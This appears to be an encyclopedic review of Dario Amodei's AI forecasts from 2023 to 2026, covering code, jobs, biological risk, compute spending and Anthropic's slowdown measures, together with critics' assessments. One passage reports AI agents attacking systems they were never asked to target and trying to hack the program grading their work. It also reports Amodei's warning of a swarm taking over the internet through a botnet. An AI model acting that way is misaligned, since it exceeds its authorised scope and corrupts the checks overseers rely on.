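# Dario Amodei's forecasting record as Anthropic CEO, 2023 to 2026

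## What Amodei predicted, and which predictions have come due

Dario Amodei is an American AI researcher and the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models. He founded the company in 2021 with his sister Daniela and five other former senior staff of OpenAI. At OpenAI, where he became vice president of research, he helped document the "scaling laws", the observation that AI systems improve predictably as developers add computing power. Many of his forecasts extend that trend.

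Since 2023 Amodei has told senators, reporters and readers of his essays when AI might write most code, displace office workers, cure diseases or make biological weapons easier to build. Four terms from the study of forecasting help in judging these predictions. *Resolution* means deciding, after the deadline, whether a forecast came true, failed or cannot be judged. *Operationalisation* means giving a loose claim a measure, a scope and a date so that someone can resolve it. A *hedge* is wording such as "could", "may" or "as early as", which makes a claim weaker than "I expect". *Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and outcomes. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen.

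Two scores measure the accuracy of probability forecasts. Suppose Ann gives an 80% chance of rain tomorrow, Ben gives 40%, and it rains. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Ann scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and Ben scores (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36, and lower is better. The *log score* compares the probabilities they gave to what happened, measured in bits, where each bit is a factor of two. Ann gave rain twice the probability that Ben did, so she leads by log₂(0.8/0.4) = 1 bit. If it had stayed dry, Ben would lead by log₂(0.6/0.2), or about 1.6 bits. Neither score applies to "it could rain", because that forecast doesn't give a probability.

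The table below therefore keeps as close as possible to Amodei's own wording. Much of it comes from the *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), submitted to a Senate subcommittee, and from two essays by Amodei, *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The best-known sentence of the jobs forecast, with the "could" and the "one to five years", is the reporters' paraphrase in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). A direct quotation appeared only in January 2026, when Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column printed extracts from *The Adolescence of Technology*.

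| Date and place | Key words | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023, Senate testimony (Amodei) | "substantial risk" that AI can "fill in all the missing pieces" of a biological attack, if guardrails are absent | July 2025 to July 2026 | Cannot be judged as worded |
| March 2025, Council on Foreign Relations | "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" | June to September 2025 | Missed for software in general; disputed inside Anthropic |
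| April 2025, essay on interpretability | "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" (a goal) | 2027 | Open |
| May 2025, Anthropic developer conference | "2026", for the first billion-dollar company with one employee | 31 December 2026 | Open |
| May 2025, interview with Axios | AI "could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs"; unemployment of 10–20% (paraphrase) | May 2026 to May 2030 | Open |
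| September 2025, public interview | "25% chance that things go really, really badly" | None | Cannot be judged |
| January 2026, essay (Amodei) | Powerful AI "could be as little as 1–2 years away" | January 2027 to January 2028; early 2027 in firmer, older wording | Open |
| January 2026, same essay, quoted by Axios | "AI will disrupt 50% of entry-level white-collar jobs over 1–5 years" | January 2027 to January 2031 | Open |
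| September 2026, essay (Amodei) | "AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years" | September 2031 to September 2036 | Open |
| September 2026, same essay (Amodei) | A swarm "capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet" | March to September 2027 | Open |

Only two of these windows have closed completely, the one for code and the one for biological weapons.

### Entry-level jobs and unemployment

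Amodei's May 2025 warning contains two predictions, one about half of all entry-level white-collar jobs, in fields such as technology, finance, law and consulting, and the other about the national unemployment rate. His longest direct quotation on the subject in the Axios article describes a future in which cancer is cured, the economy grows at 10% a year "and 20% of people don't have jobs". The reporters introduced this as one very possible scenario.

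The window runs from May 2026 to May 2030. Six of its 48 months have passed without the event, which is only weak evidence against the forecast. If a reader took "could" to mean a 50% chance, spread evenly over the window, Bayes' rule lowers that estimate to about 47%. A reader who took "could" to mean "conceivably might" has nothing to revise.

The trend is more informative, and unemployment has moved in the opposite direction from Amodei's prediction. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), published on 4 December, gives a US unemployment rate of 4.0% for November, down from 4.5% a year earlier. Among people with at least a bachelor's degree, the rate fell from 2.9% to 2.4%. A 10% rate would require about ten million more unemployed people than the 6.9 million the bureau counted.

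These figures make the job market look somewhat better than it is. Rainey (2026) notes in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that the rate fell in November because workers dropped out of the labour market, and that the labour force has shrunk by a million in a year. If the share of adults working or looking for work had stayed at its November 2025 level, and all the missing people counted as unemployed, the rate would now be about 5.0%. This rough upper bound, calculated from the bureau's figures, overstates the problem because it ignores retirement, and it is still only half the low end of Amodei's range.

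The evidence in Amodei's favour concerns young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP that cover millions of US workers through June 2026. It finds no economy-wide displacement, but employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their less exposed peers. Older workers showed no comparable gap. Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of young workers in the most exposed occupations fell by about 11%, while the number in less exposed ones grew by about 10%. This was mostly because employers hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. The declines were also concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, as one would expect if Amodei were right about the mechanism.

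It is unclear whether AI caused the gap. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the new results, the three economists call the patterns descriptive. They report that the gap remains when they leave out technology firms or control for interest rates and remote work, but shrinks when they account for education. They also report that some of the divergence began before generative AI was in wide use and that the gap is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys.

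*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no spike in unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026 compared with earlier summers. Unemployment among young graduates usually peaks in those months, when a new class enters the job market. The paper, which used the government's monthly household survey, also found no significant rise relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. The official rate leaves out graduates who want a job but are not actively searching. Including them raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate also showed no significant increase in 2026. Recent graduates do have a higher unemployment rate than workers as a whole, according to New York Fed data reported in NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), but economists are unsure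 that AI is the reason.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. A graduate who can't find work as a junior programmer and takes a job in an occupation less exposed to AI widens the gap in the payroll data but doesn't raise the unemployment rate. Entry-level jobs could therefore decline for some time, as Amodei forecast, without the rise in unemployment he also forecast.

Some of the sharpest doubts come from inside Anthropic. In March 2026 Fortune (2026) reported on research in which the company estimated that a doubling of unemployment in the most exposed quarter of occupations, from 3% to 6%, would be clearly detectable, and found that it had not happened. In July Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote that he saw no significant impact of AI on the US labour market and did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's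 head of economics just explained*, contrasts McCrory's reasoning with Amodei's. McCrory thinks AI's abilities are too uneven for it to replace workers wholesale, since no occupation in the Labor Department's catalogue has all of its tasks handled by Claude. Amodei regards AI as a general substitute for human labour that is moving too fast for the job market to recover as it usually does.

In September, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which McCrory co-wrote, modelled modest, substantial and extreme change up to 2030. According to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), unemployment rises only to 4.6% in the substantial scenario, where AI does 12% of tasks and the economy is 8.3% larger than it would be without AI. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost a third of the economy's work and unemployment reaches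 nearly 12%. The low end of Amodei's 10 to 20% range is therefore close to the worst case that Anthropic's own institute modelled, in which unemployment reaches that level in the last year of his forecast window.

Amodei has reworded the forecast more than once. The January 2026 essay replaced the Axios article's "could" with the firmer "will", but replaced "wipe out" with the vaguer "disrupt". It also restarted the forecast period. Fortune (2026) reported that he repeated the prediction at Davos that month, and that he stops at 50% because AI as capable as humans will take time to spread through society. In May, according to Lichtenberg, he argued that when AI automates 90% of a job, the remaining 10% expands to fill people's time and multiplies their output. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* described a "decent possibility" of significant enduring job loss, with no percentage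 or date.

The forecast is still open. Unemployment has moved away from the predicted range, while entry-level work has moved towards the prediction but started far from it. No official statistic counts "entry-level white-collar jobs", and the payroll gap is about the closest proxy. It grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, and at that pace would reach roughly 36% by May 2030. Amodei would object to this linear projection because he expects the pace to increase, but so far the gap has widened steadily, without a jump.

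### Biological weapons

The period covered by the oldest warning in the table has ended. In July 2023, Amodei told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee about six months of work with biosecurity experts on whether AI models could supply the difficult steps in causing biological harm that a person cannot find on Google or in a textbook. Models at the time supplied some of them, "incompletely and unreliably". Extending the trend by two to three years, Amodei saw a substantial risk that AI would supply all of them "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place". The Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* quotes a blunter spoken version, which links the missing pieces directly to many more actors carrying out large-scale attacks and does not mention guardrails.

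That condition makes the written forecast hard to resolve, because developers did install guardrails. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stricter security and filtering, which it calls AI Safety Level 3, because it could no longer rule out from its tests that the model would meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make such a weapon. Anthropic did not claim that the model could definitely do so. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent two months later, also without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice do severe harm.

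In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site got a less alarming result from a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks modelled on the steps for rebuilding a virus. Few in either group finished the whole sequence, and access to AI models made no significant difference compared with the internet alone. The group with AI did somewhat better on most individual tasks, but chance could explain the margins. The models in the trial are now well over a year old, so the result is only weak evidence about the later part of the period Amodei's prediction covers.

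In June 2026, a month before the three-year mark, Amodei wrote that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had shown the risks to cybersecurity to be very real, and that biological risks "may soon follow". By his account, the cybersecurity risks came first, although in his 2023 testimony he had named both risks and treated biology as the chief concern.

Amodei forecast a capability, not its use, so the absence of a biological attack does not count as a miss. In the January 2026 extracts printed by Axios, he said he would bet against attacks happening as soon as they became widely possible. He can fairly be credited with the timing of the worry, since within about two years leading developers were treating the risk as one they could not rule out. No one has publicly demonstrated the stronger claim, that a model without safeguards can take an unskilled person through every step.

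### Four forecasts that are still open

At Anthropic's developer conference in May 2025, Amodei was asked what year the first billion-dollar company with a single human employee would appear, and he answered 2026. The deadline is less than four weeks away. In the June 2026 essay, he repeated the prediction without the date and cited as evidence teams of "only a few people" with hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. Investors may well value such a business at more than a billion dollars, so on this evidence the condition still unmet was having only one employee. He never specified whether "billion-dollar" meant value or sales, or whether contractors count.

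In April 2025 Amodei wrote that Anthropic had a goal of using interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. Because this is a goal rather than a prediction, missing it would not necessarily mean that Amodei had forecast wrongly. To judge whether Anthropic met it, someone would need a list of model problems, a detection rate that counts as reliable, and a decision on whether "by 2027" means the start or the end of that year.

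Amodei's prediction about disease now has a firmer date. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* envisaged 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, counted from the arrival of powerful AI, his term for AI that is better than Nobel Prize winners in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and can run in millions of copies. The September 2026 version counts from now. The early end of that range, 2031, looks difficult by his own figures. In the June essay, he wrote that a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through US or European regulators, so one that enters the pipeline today would emerge in 2033 or 2034. Cures by 2031 would have to come from drugs already in trials or from much faster approval, which is one of the reforms he calls for in that essay.

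A 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, prompted Amodei's newest forecast. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their work. The damage was minimal. Amodei argued that a more capable swarm with the same disregard for instructions could do catastrophic harm, and that within 6 to 12 months one might be able to seize the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He called this "my worry". A takeover before September 2027 would confirm the forecast, but because it concerns what such a swarm could do, it could also be correct if no takeover happens. He published it to argue that companies should slow down. If they do, his estimate of 6 to 12 months will no longer apply, because he based it on accelerating progress.

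### The 25% estimate

In September 2025 Amodei put the chance that things go "really, really badly" with AI at 25%, the top of the 10 to 25% range he has also given. Unlike most of the predictions in the table, this one includes a probability, which is required to calculate a Brier score. But he gave no date, so the question stays open however many years pass without a catastrophe. He also didn't specify how bad the outcome would have to be. Human extinction would surely qualify, but it's unclear whether a lasting dictatorship or a very destructive war would.

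Suppose someone fixed both faults by setting a definition and a deadline of 2050. If the catastrophe happened, there might be nobody left to score the forecast. If it didn't, Amodei's 25% would get a respectable Brier score of (0.25 − 0)² = 0.0625, and a forecast of 5% would get a better one, 0.0025. On the log score, the 5% forecast would lead by log₂(0.95/0.75), about a third of a bit. That difference is too small to show which forecaster understood the risk better. Judging calibration requires many forecasts made at the same level of confidence, and this forecast covers only one event.

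## How critics and supporters judge the record

Because so few of Amodei's forecasts can be scored, people judge his record by how he behaves after a forecast turns out wrong, whether events are moving the way he predicted, and what Anthropic does with its money and models.

### Too aggressive and slow to concede

In October 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, examined Amodei's forecast that AI would soon write 90% of code. Amodei had by then said it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, and qualified this a moment later. Greenblatt's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concluded that the prediction had probably failed even there. The miss itself did not trouble him much, and by his rough estimate he would have beaten Amodei on it by little more than one bit. He was more concerned that Amodei had claimed success and never clearly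 retracted the claim.

Ranking the two faults this way is reasonable because listeners can correct for a forecaster who is always too early by adding some months to his predictions. If his reports of how things turned out are also unreliable, they no longer know how many months to add.

Greenblatt also noted that Amodei stood to gain from seeming to have been right and from giving the impression that AI was advancing quickly. He therefore puts little trust in Amodei's off-the-cuff statements, especially where Anthropic benefits from them. He does believe specific claims in the company's system cards, the technical reports it publishes with new models, because more safeguards against falsehood apply there. He also alleged that Anthropic's leaders tend to leave convenient misconceptions uncorrected. His main examples were the beliefs that the company would not push the frontier of AI capability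 and that its safety policy would keep it from imposing large risks. This was his impression, and he didn't document it in the post.

Greenblatt argued that a reputation for hype would hurt Anthropic more than most companies, because part of its plan for reducing catastrophic risk is to be a trusted source on how capable and dangerous AI has become. If officials come to discount Amodei's forecasts as salesmanship, they will probably discount his warnings too. Anthropic itself treats his reputation as a business asset. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* that the company listed it among the risk factors in its share prospectus.

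Greenblatt is not sceptical about AI, and puts the chance that misaligned AI systems take over the world within ten years at about 20%. He also conceded that people often misinterpret Amodei, who said only that "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all code after twelve months. He worried that his criticism would discourage executives from making predictions. He wanted Amodei to make more predictions, over shorter periods and with clear criteria, and to admit which ones failed.

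A related complaint concerns jobs. The headline of Lichtenberg (2026), *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, continues "now he's changing the narrative". Revising a forecast isn't a fault in itself, since a good forecaster does so as evidence comes in, but Greenblatt's standard also requires the forecaster to announce the revision and admit what was wrong with the old version.

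Amodei answered part of this criticism in February 2026, when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that people had repeatedly mistaken his claim about lines of code for a claim that companies would need 90% fewer engineers. Many people did make that mistake, but Greenblatt's objection was about lines of code, so Amodei's answer doesn't address it.

### Right about the direction, early on the dates

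Amodei's defenders compare him with other people forecasting at the same time. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, calls the code prediction "still clearly wrong", but less wrong than the predictions of those who expected little from AI coding. He also counts its boldness in Amodei's favour. He reasons that a forecaster who expects a change in six months, when everyone else expects it in five years, could predict two years and still look brilliant if he is right. Mowshowitz thinks only someone committed to saying what he believes would give the shorter figure. The argument works if a forecaster's reward is a reputation for accuracy. It is weaker for someone who sells AI, because he benefits from the impression of rapid progress straight away, whether or not the forecast comes true.

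An older prediction has held up better. In 2023 Amodei told Patel to expect, in about three years, systems that would be hard to tell apart from a generally well-educated person in an hour's conversation. When they spoke again in 2026, Patel judged this basically accurate, but he was dissatisfied that such systems still couldn't automate large parts of office work, which he had associated with that capability. Mowshowitz thought it was still easy to tell the difference but that Amodei was right in spirit.

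In Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei says the technology has advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two". That margin is small compared with the decade or so he has followed the trend, but it is as long as the whole period covered by a one- or two-year forecast.

Greenblatt took the "three to six months" in Amodei's code prediction to mean about four and a half, and expected the true figure to be 9 to 15 months. By his estimate, Amodei was off by only seven or eight months, but the change took nearly three times as long as predicted. At the same ratio, a two-year forecast would take more than five years to come true. One case can't show whether Amodei's longer predictions will be off by a similar number of months or by a similar ratio.

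Some independent forecasters have moved towards Amodei. The AI Futures Project, best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, estimates when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid 2030. They relied mainly on data from METR, which measures the length of the tasks AI can complete by how long they take people. Both had previously assumed that this length doubled every 5.5 months, but Kokotajlo now thought it doubled every 4 months and Lifland every 4.5.

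The group also gave some weight to the views of company researchers. Some whom it respected still expected automated AI research sooner than the group did, and were "doubling down". The group reasoned that if nobody at the AI companies thought such automation possible by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some do expect it must count at least slightly in its favour. It called this far from conclusive, since many other researchers expect it later. The group did not name Amodei.

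The METR trend supports Amodei better, because it doesn't depend on anyone's sincerity. But his date of early 2027 is still more than a year before Kokotajlo's revised date of mid 2028, which refers only to software engineering, a lower bar than powerful AI.

One of Amodei's forecasts also has support from a critic of his company. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, publicly accused both companies of behaving irresponsibly. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and AI whistleblower Jacob Coxon agree* (Ma, 2026) reports that Coxon expected AI capabilities to become "quite scary" within six months to a year, close to Amodei's timing for a dangerous swarm of agents. Coxon's agreement makes it less likely that the forecast is just marketing. It is weaker evidence that the forecast is right, because people who have worked in the same laboratories have seen much of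 the same evidence and may share the same mistakes.

That same weekend Amodei appeared to admit an error in the opposite direction. CBS News presented a video from the interview behind *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* as Amodei saying he didn't appreciate how fast AI would progress. The wording is the network's paraphrase, but it fits the essay he published that weekend, in which he wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer. In February he had told Patel that progress was roughly on schedule.

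If he did underestimate the pace, he has erred in both directions, which counts against the charge that he simply exaggerates. By Greenblatt's standard, though, this is an easy admission. Conceding that his product is improving faster than he expected does a chief executive much less harm than conceding the opposite.

### What Anthropic's spending implies

An executive who sells AI has reasons to sound confident whatever he believes, so some observers look at how he spends his company's money. Patel asked Amodei why Anthropic was not buying all the computing power it could get. He argued that if the company will soon have a "country of geniuses in a data center", Amodei's phrase for powerful AI, the computing power to run it would be worth trillions of dollars.

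Amodei replied that Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, to an annual rate of roughly $10 billion at the start of 2026. At that pace it would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion a year later. Data centres take a year or two to build or reserve, so Anthropic would have to commit to the spending well before it saw the revenue. If it committed to spending $1 trillion a year from the end of 2027 but revenue grew only fivefold a year, revenue would be $250 billion by then, a quarter of the bill. If the last tenfold rise came a year late, revenue would be $100 billion. Amodei said that even $800 billion in revenue would not prevent bankruptcy.

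How much confidence his refusal implies depends on the stakes. If a successful bet would double the company's value and a failed one would destroy it, the bet is worth making only when the chance of success is above 50%. If success would add just a quarter to the company's value, the chance has to be above 80%. Amodei argued that the extra gain was modest because additional computing power brings diminishing returns. His refusal therefore means he was not nearly certain of success, though he may have thought it more likely than not.

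Amodei gave 90% odds of a "country of geniuses" within ten years, but called one to three years a hunch, "more like a 50/50 thing". He was even less sure about revenue, which he thought might follow one or two years after the technology, or at a stretch five. If the technology has an even chance of arriving in time, and the revenue then has an even chance of following quickly enough, a large bet on compute pays off one time in four, which is too risky to stake a company on. Caution about buying compute therefore fits the 50% hunch well, but fits badly with any firm statement that powerful AI will arrive by early 2027. Amodei evidently regards a one-year delay as a real possibility, since he asked what would happen if the geniuses came in mid-2028 instead of mid-2027, and answered that a company that had bought too much compute would go bankrupt.

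Patel objected that real geniuses would not have to wait for customers, because they could start their own companies or work on improving AI. He argued that if Amodei's forecast of one to three years was right, Anthropic should want $10 trillion of computing power by 2029 at the latest. Patel thought Amodei was being as cautious as someone who expects AI to take ten years to generate trillions of dollars. Amodei rejected this, saying he found it hard to see how AI revenue could fail to reach trillions before 2030. He added that the industry as a whole was on course to spend trillions a year on computing power by 2028 or 2029, as his forecast would require.

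Mowshowitz mostly sides with Patel and thinks Amodei sounds more confident than his business decisions reflect. But he points out that a company might hold back because sellers don't have enough computing power to offer, or because lenders and investors won't pay for it. A comparison with other companies supports his point. Ma (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* that Amazon planned to spend $200 billion in 2026, Alphabet up to $185 billion and Meta up to $135 billion. If spending directly measured belief, Amazon would have the shortest timelines in the industry. These companies also have large established businesses that would carry them through a mistake.

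Anthropic bought too little computing power. In February Amodei had guessed that revenue growth would slow somewhat during 2026. Fortune (2026) reported in May that the company had planned for tenfold growth, but that revenue and usage had grown at an annualised rate of 80-fold in the first quarter, or about threefold in three months. Amodei blamed this for the shortage of computing power. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that growth then slowed in the third quarter, and puts the company's commitments for computing power at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic evidently became willing to commit far more once the revenue had arrived.

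### What the slowdown measures imply

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports two measures that Amodei announced on 30 November 2026, both of which delay Anthropic's work. After training each model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it in research to improve later models. This is an experiment, meant as a first step towards limiting recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their more capable successors. Anthropic has also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment. No security incident prompted the delay.

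Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. His own timetable gives that some support, since six weeks is about 12 to 23% of the 6 to 12 months in his September warning about a swarm. The 14-day wait is only 4 to 8% of that period.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström considers the 14-day wait almost worthless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he supposes that there are six more generations of Claude between the start of runaway self-improvement and the point where nobody can stop it. Six waits would then postpone disaster by 84 days, and he thinks six generations may be a gross overestimate. He leaves out the training delay, which would add another 42 days, but including it would hardly change his mind. He compares Amodei to a driver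 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 km/h when he ought to stop the car.

Häggström also objects that Amodei wants the law to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on every company but won't adopt one alone. Amodei defends this position in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), arguing that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable because authoritarian states must not build AI first and because careful developers can make the risks very small. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Häggström answers that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever competitors do.

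Critics and supporters disagree about what a person who sincerely believed in the danger would do, so the size of the measures is a poor guide to what Amodei believes. Someone who put the risk of catastrophe at 25% and expected rivals to race ahead regardless could settle on 14 days in good faith, but someone who put the risk at 2% and wanted favourable coverage could also settle on 14 days.

The timing also weakens the measures as evidence. Ortutay (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November after an offering that raised $81 billion, so an announcement 11 days later could not reduce the proceeds. Mowshowitz read the prospectus for that offering as telling investors that Anthropic would lose to its rivals unless it achieved recursive self-improvement. He also concluded that Anthropic would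 do no more to slow down on its own than admit outside evaluators. The November measures go only slightly further than that.

### Two questions behind the disagreement

Much of the dispute is about how to score a forecast, including whether a late or narrower success counts. Readers will think Amodei did well on code if they accept AI writing 90% of it at one company, some months after the deadline, but will think he missed badly if they took him to mean software in general, and on time.

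Scoring Amodei's record also requires deciding what probability a hedged forecast carries. He seldom gives one, and when he does, the figure can shift. In the conversation with Patel, he gave his ten-year forecast 90% and later "99%, 95%". In most of his forecasts he says only "could" or "may". If the event doesn't happen, reading "could" as 20% gives him a Brier score of 0.04, which is very good, while reading it as 70% gives him 0.49, which is worse than the 0.25 he would get for a forecast of 50%.

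## Did AI write 90% of code on schedule, and how was the claim restated?

Amodei made his forecast about code on 10 March 2025, while answering a question about jobs. Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, had asked whether AI would let people do far more than before or leave them all on the sofa, living on a universal basic income. According to the Council's transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei used programming as his example because AI was progressing fastest there. He described a world in which AI writes 90% of the code and said "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it.

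Amodei expected programmers to still decide what an app was for, settle its overall design, fit it to other people's code and judge whether it was secure. He thought programmers would become more productive as long as AI was bad at those tasks, but that AI would eventually take over those too.

"I think we'll be there" is a statement of what he expected, and it was wrong if AI was not writing 90% of code by 10 September 2025. He said only "may" in the twelve-month claim, so it is compatible with almost any outcome in March 2026. He gave no probability for either claim. A few minutes earlier he had said he was 70 or 80% confident about AI that matches Nobel Prize winners, but that figure does not apply to the forecast about code.

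He also didn't say whose code he meant. "What we are finding" suggests that he was generalising from Anthropic's experience, while "the world" sounds like everybody's software. His audience, at a foreign policy think tank, had little reason to think he meant only one company's code. Business Insider took the broad reading, reporting that AI could be writing all the code "in our software" within a year (quoted in Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder*, 2026).

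On either reading, AI was far from writing 90% of code when Amodei made the forecast. Anthropic's research institute reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote only a low single-digit percentage of the company's merged code before the coding tool Claude Code came out in February 2025. Merged code is code that a team accepts into its shared code base, so the figure excludes scripts that someone runs once and discards. By this measure, Amodei was forecasting a rise from a few per cent to 90% in half a year.

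### How Amodei restated the claim

In September 2025, as the six months ran out, Amodei said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic. This narrowed the claim to his own company and replaced a single figure with a range. At the low end of that range, people write 30% of the code, three times as much as at the high end. Greenblatt, who collected these statements, suspects that Amodei had only a vague sense of the share.

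The next month Amodei told Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, that he had predicted 90% within six months, though his original forecast was three to six months. He said this was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and a number of companies it worked with. Seconds later, when Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all the code at Anthropic, Amodei answered "on many teams", and not uniformly. Journalists reported his earlier, broader claim.

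At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Amodei changed the measure from lines of code to the whole job. *'We're 6-12 Months Away From AI Doing Everything Software Engineers Do'* (Rahul M, 2026) quotes him as saying "I think… I don't know… we might be six to twelve months away" from a model that does "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do from start to finish. This was a new forecast, with a window from July 2026 to January 2027, and he hedged it far more heavily than the one about 90% of code. Even so, the hedges were lost in coverage such as *Anthropic CEO Says AI Could Replace Software Engineers* (Small, 2026), which opened with the idea that engineers might soon be an extinct species.

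In February 2026 Amodei told Patel that the forecasts belonged on a scale. The lowest step is AI writing 90% of the lines of code, and the next is 100%. Above those, AI does 90% of engineers' tasks from start to finish, including compiling code, setting up computing clusters, testing features and writing memos, and then all of the tasks engineers do today. At the top, demand for software engineers falls by 90%, which he also expects. He said the lowest step had "happened, at least at some places", including Anthropic, and called it "a very weak criterion".

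The scale has some basis in the original forecast, which already separated writing code from designing software. But Amodei did not call 90% a weak criterion in March 2025, and missing a weak criterion is more embarrassing than missing a hard one. He also dated the forecast to "eight or nine months ago", when it was eleven months old. That error would move the outer deadline from September to as late as December 2025, making the outcome look more punctual than it was. His Davos forecast also became less urgent. About three weeks after saying that AI might do most or all of software engineering within six to twelve months, he gave one to two years for end-to-end coding.

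### Claude's share of the code at Anthropic

In October 2025, seven months after the forecast, Greenblatt estimated that Claude wrote about half of the merged code across Anthropic. A minority of teams had reached roughly 90%. If throwaway scripts counted, the company-wide share was probably closer to 90% than to 50%, but he doubted that many people would understand the forecast that way. His own fairly generous definition included any code of a kind that employees might have written themselves, even if they would never have got round to it, but excluded code that AI systems produce during their own training. He estimated that the share would reach 90% 9 to 15 months after the forecast, between December 2025 and June 2026.

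Greenblatt relied partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, so outsiders could not check his figure. Another employee had claimed 90% at a conference called The Curve, a claim Greenblatt considered plainly false. Anthropic's later numbers fit his estimate well. Claude's share of merged code rose from a few per cent in February 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026, and October 2025 is about halfway between those dates.

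Anthropic's staff continued to give higher figures in conversation than the company gave in its reports. Fortune (2026) reported that in January 2026 Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, put the share of code written by AI across the company at "pretty much 100%". He had not edited code by hand for more than two months, and had submitted 22 changes in one day and 27 the day before, all written entirely by Claude. Four months later, the institute put the company's share at "more than 80%". Anthropic explained in a footnote that its leaders' public estimates of 90% or more include scripts and experimental code, while the lower figure covers only lines merged to production.

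Citing the amended share prospectus of 2 November, Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026. That was 18 months after the forecast and a year after its latest deadline.

The real date was probably somewhat earlier, because the official counts understate Claude's share. Anthropic can't trace every line that Claude writes, and some of the remaining lines come from other automatic tools. The volume of code gives a rough check. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Engineers who still typed as much as they had in 2024 would have typed 12.5% of that, and many had stopped typing code altogether. Claude's share of the code that people and AI wrote could therefore have reached 90% by about the middle of 2026,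 near the late end of Greenblatt's range.

### Software outside Anthropic

AI was almost certainly not writing 90% of code across the software industry by the September 2025 deadline. A month later, Claude was writing only about half of the merged code at Anthropic, which makes one of the leading coding tools and has strong reasons to use it heavily. Most companies were further behind. Amodei told Patel that large enterprises adopt Claude Code many months later than start-ups because lawyers and security staff have to approve it and executives have to justify the cost to one another.

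The claim looked more plausible after a year. John Gruber, who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, had put the forecast in his calendar expecting to laugh at it, but on 13 March 2026 he wrote that AI might well be generating 90% of new lines of code, and probably more. He was guessing, on the reasoning that people might be writing about as many lines as they did a year earlier while AI produced perhaps ten times as many, often for apps and services that nobody would otherwise have built.

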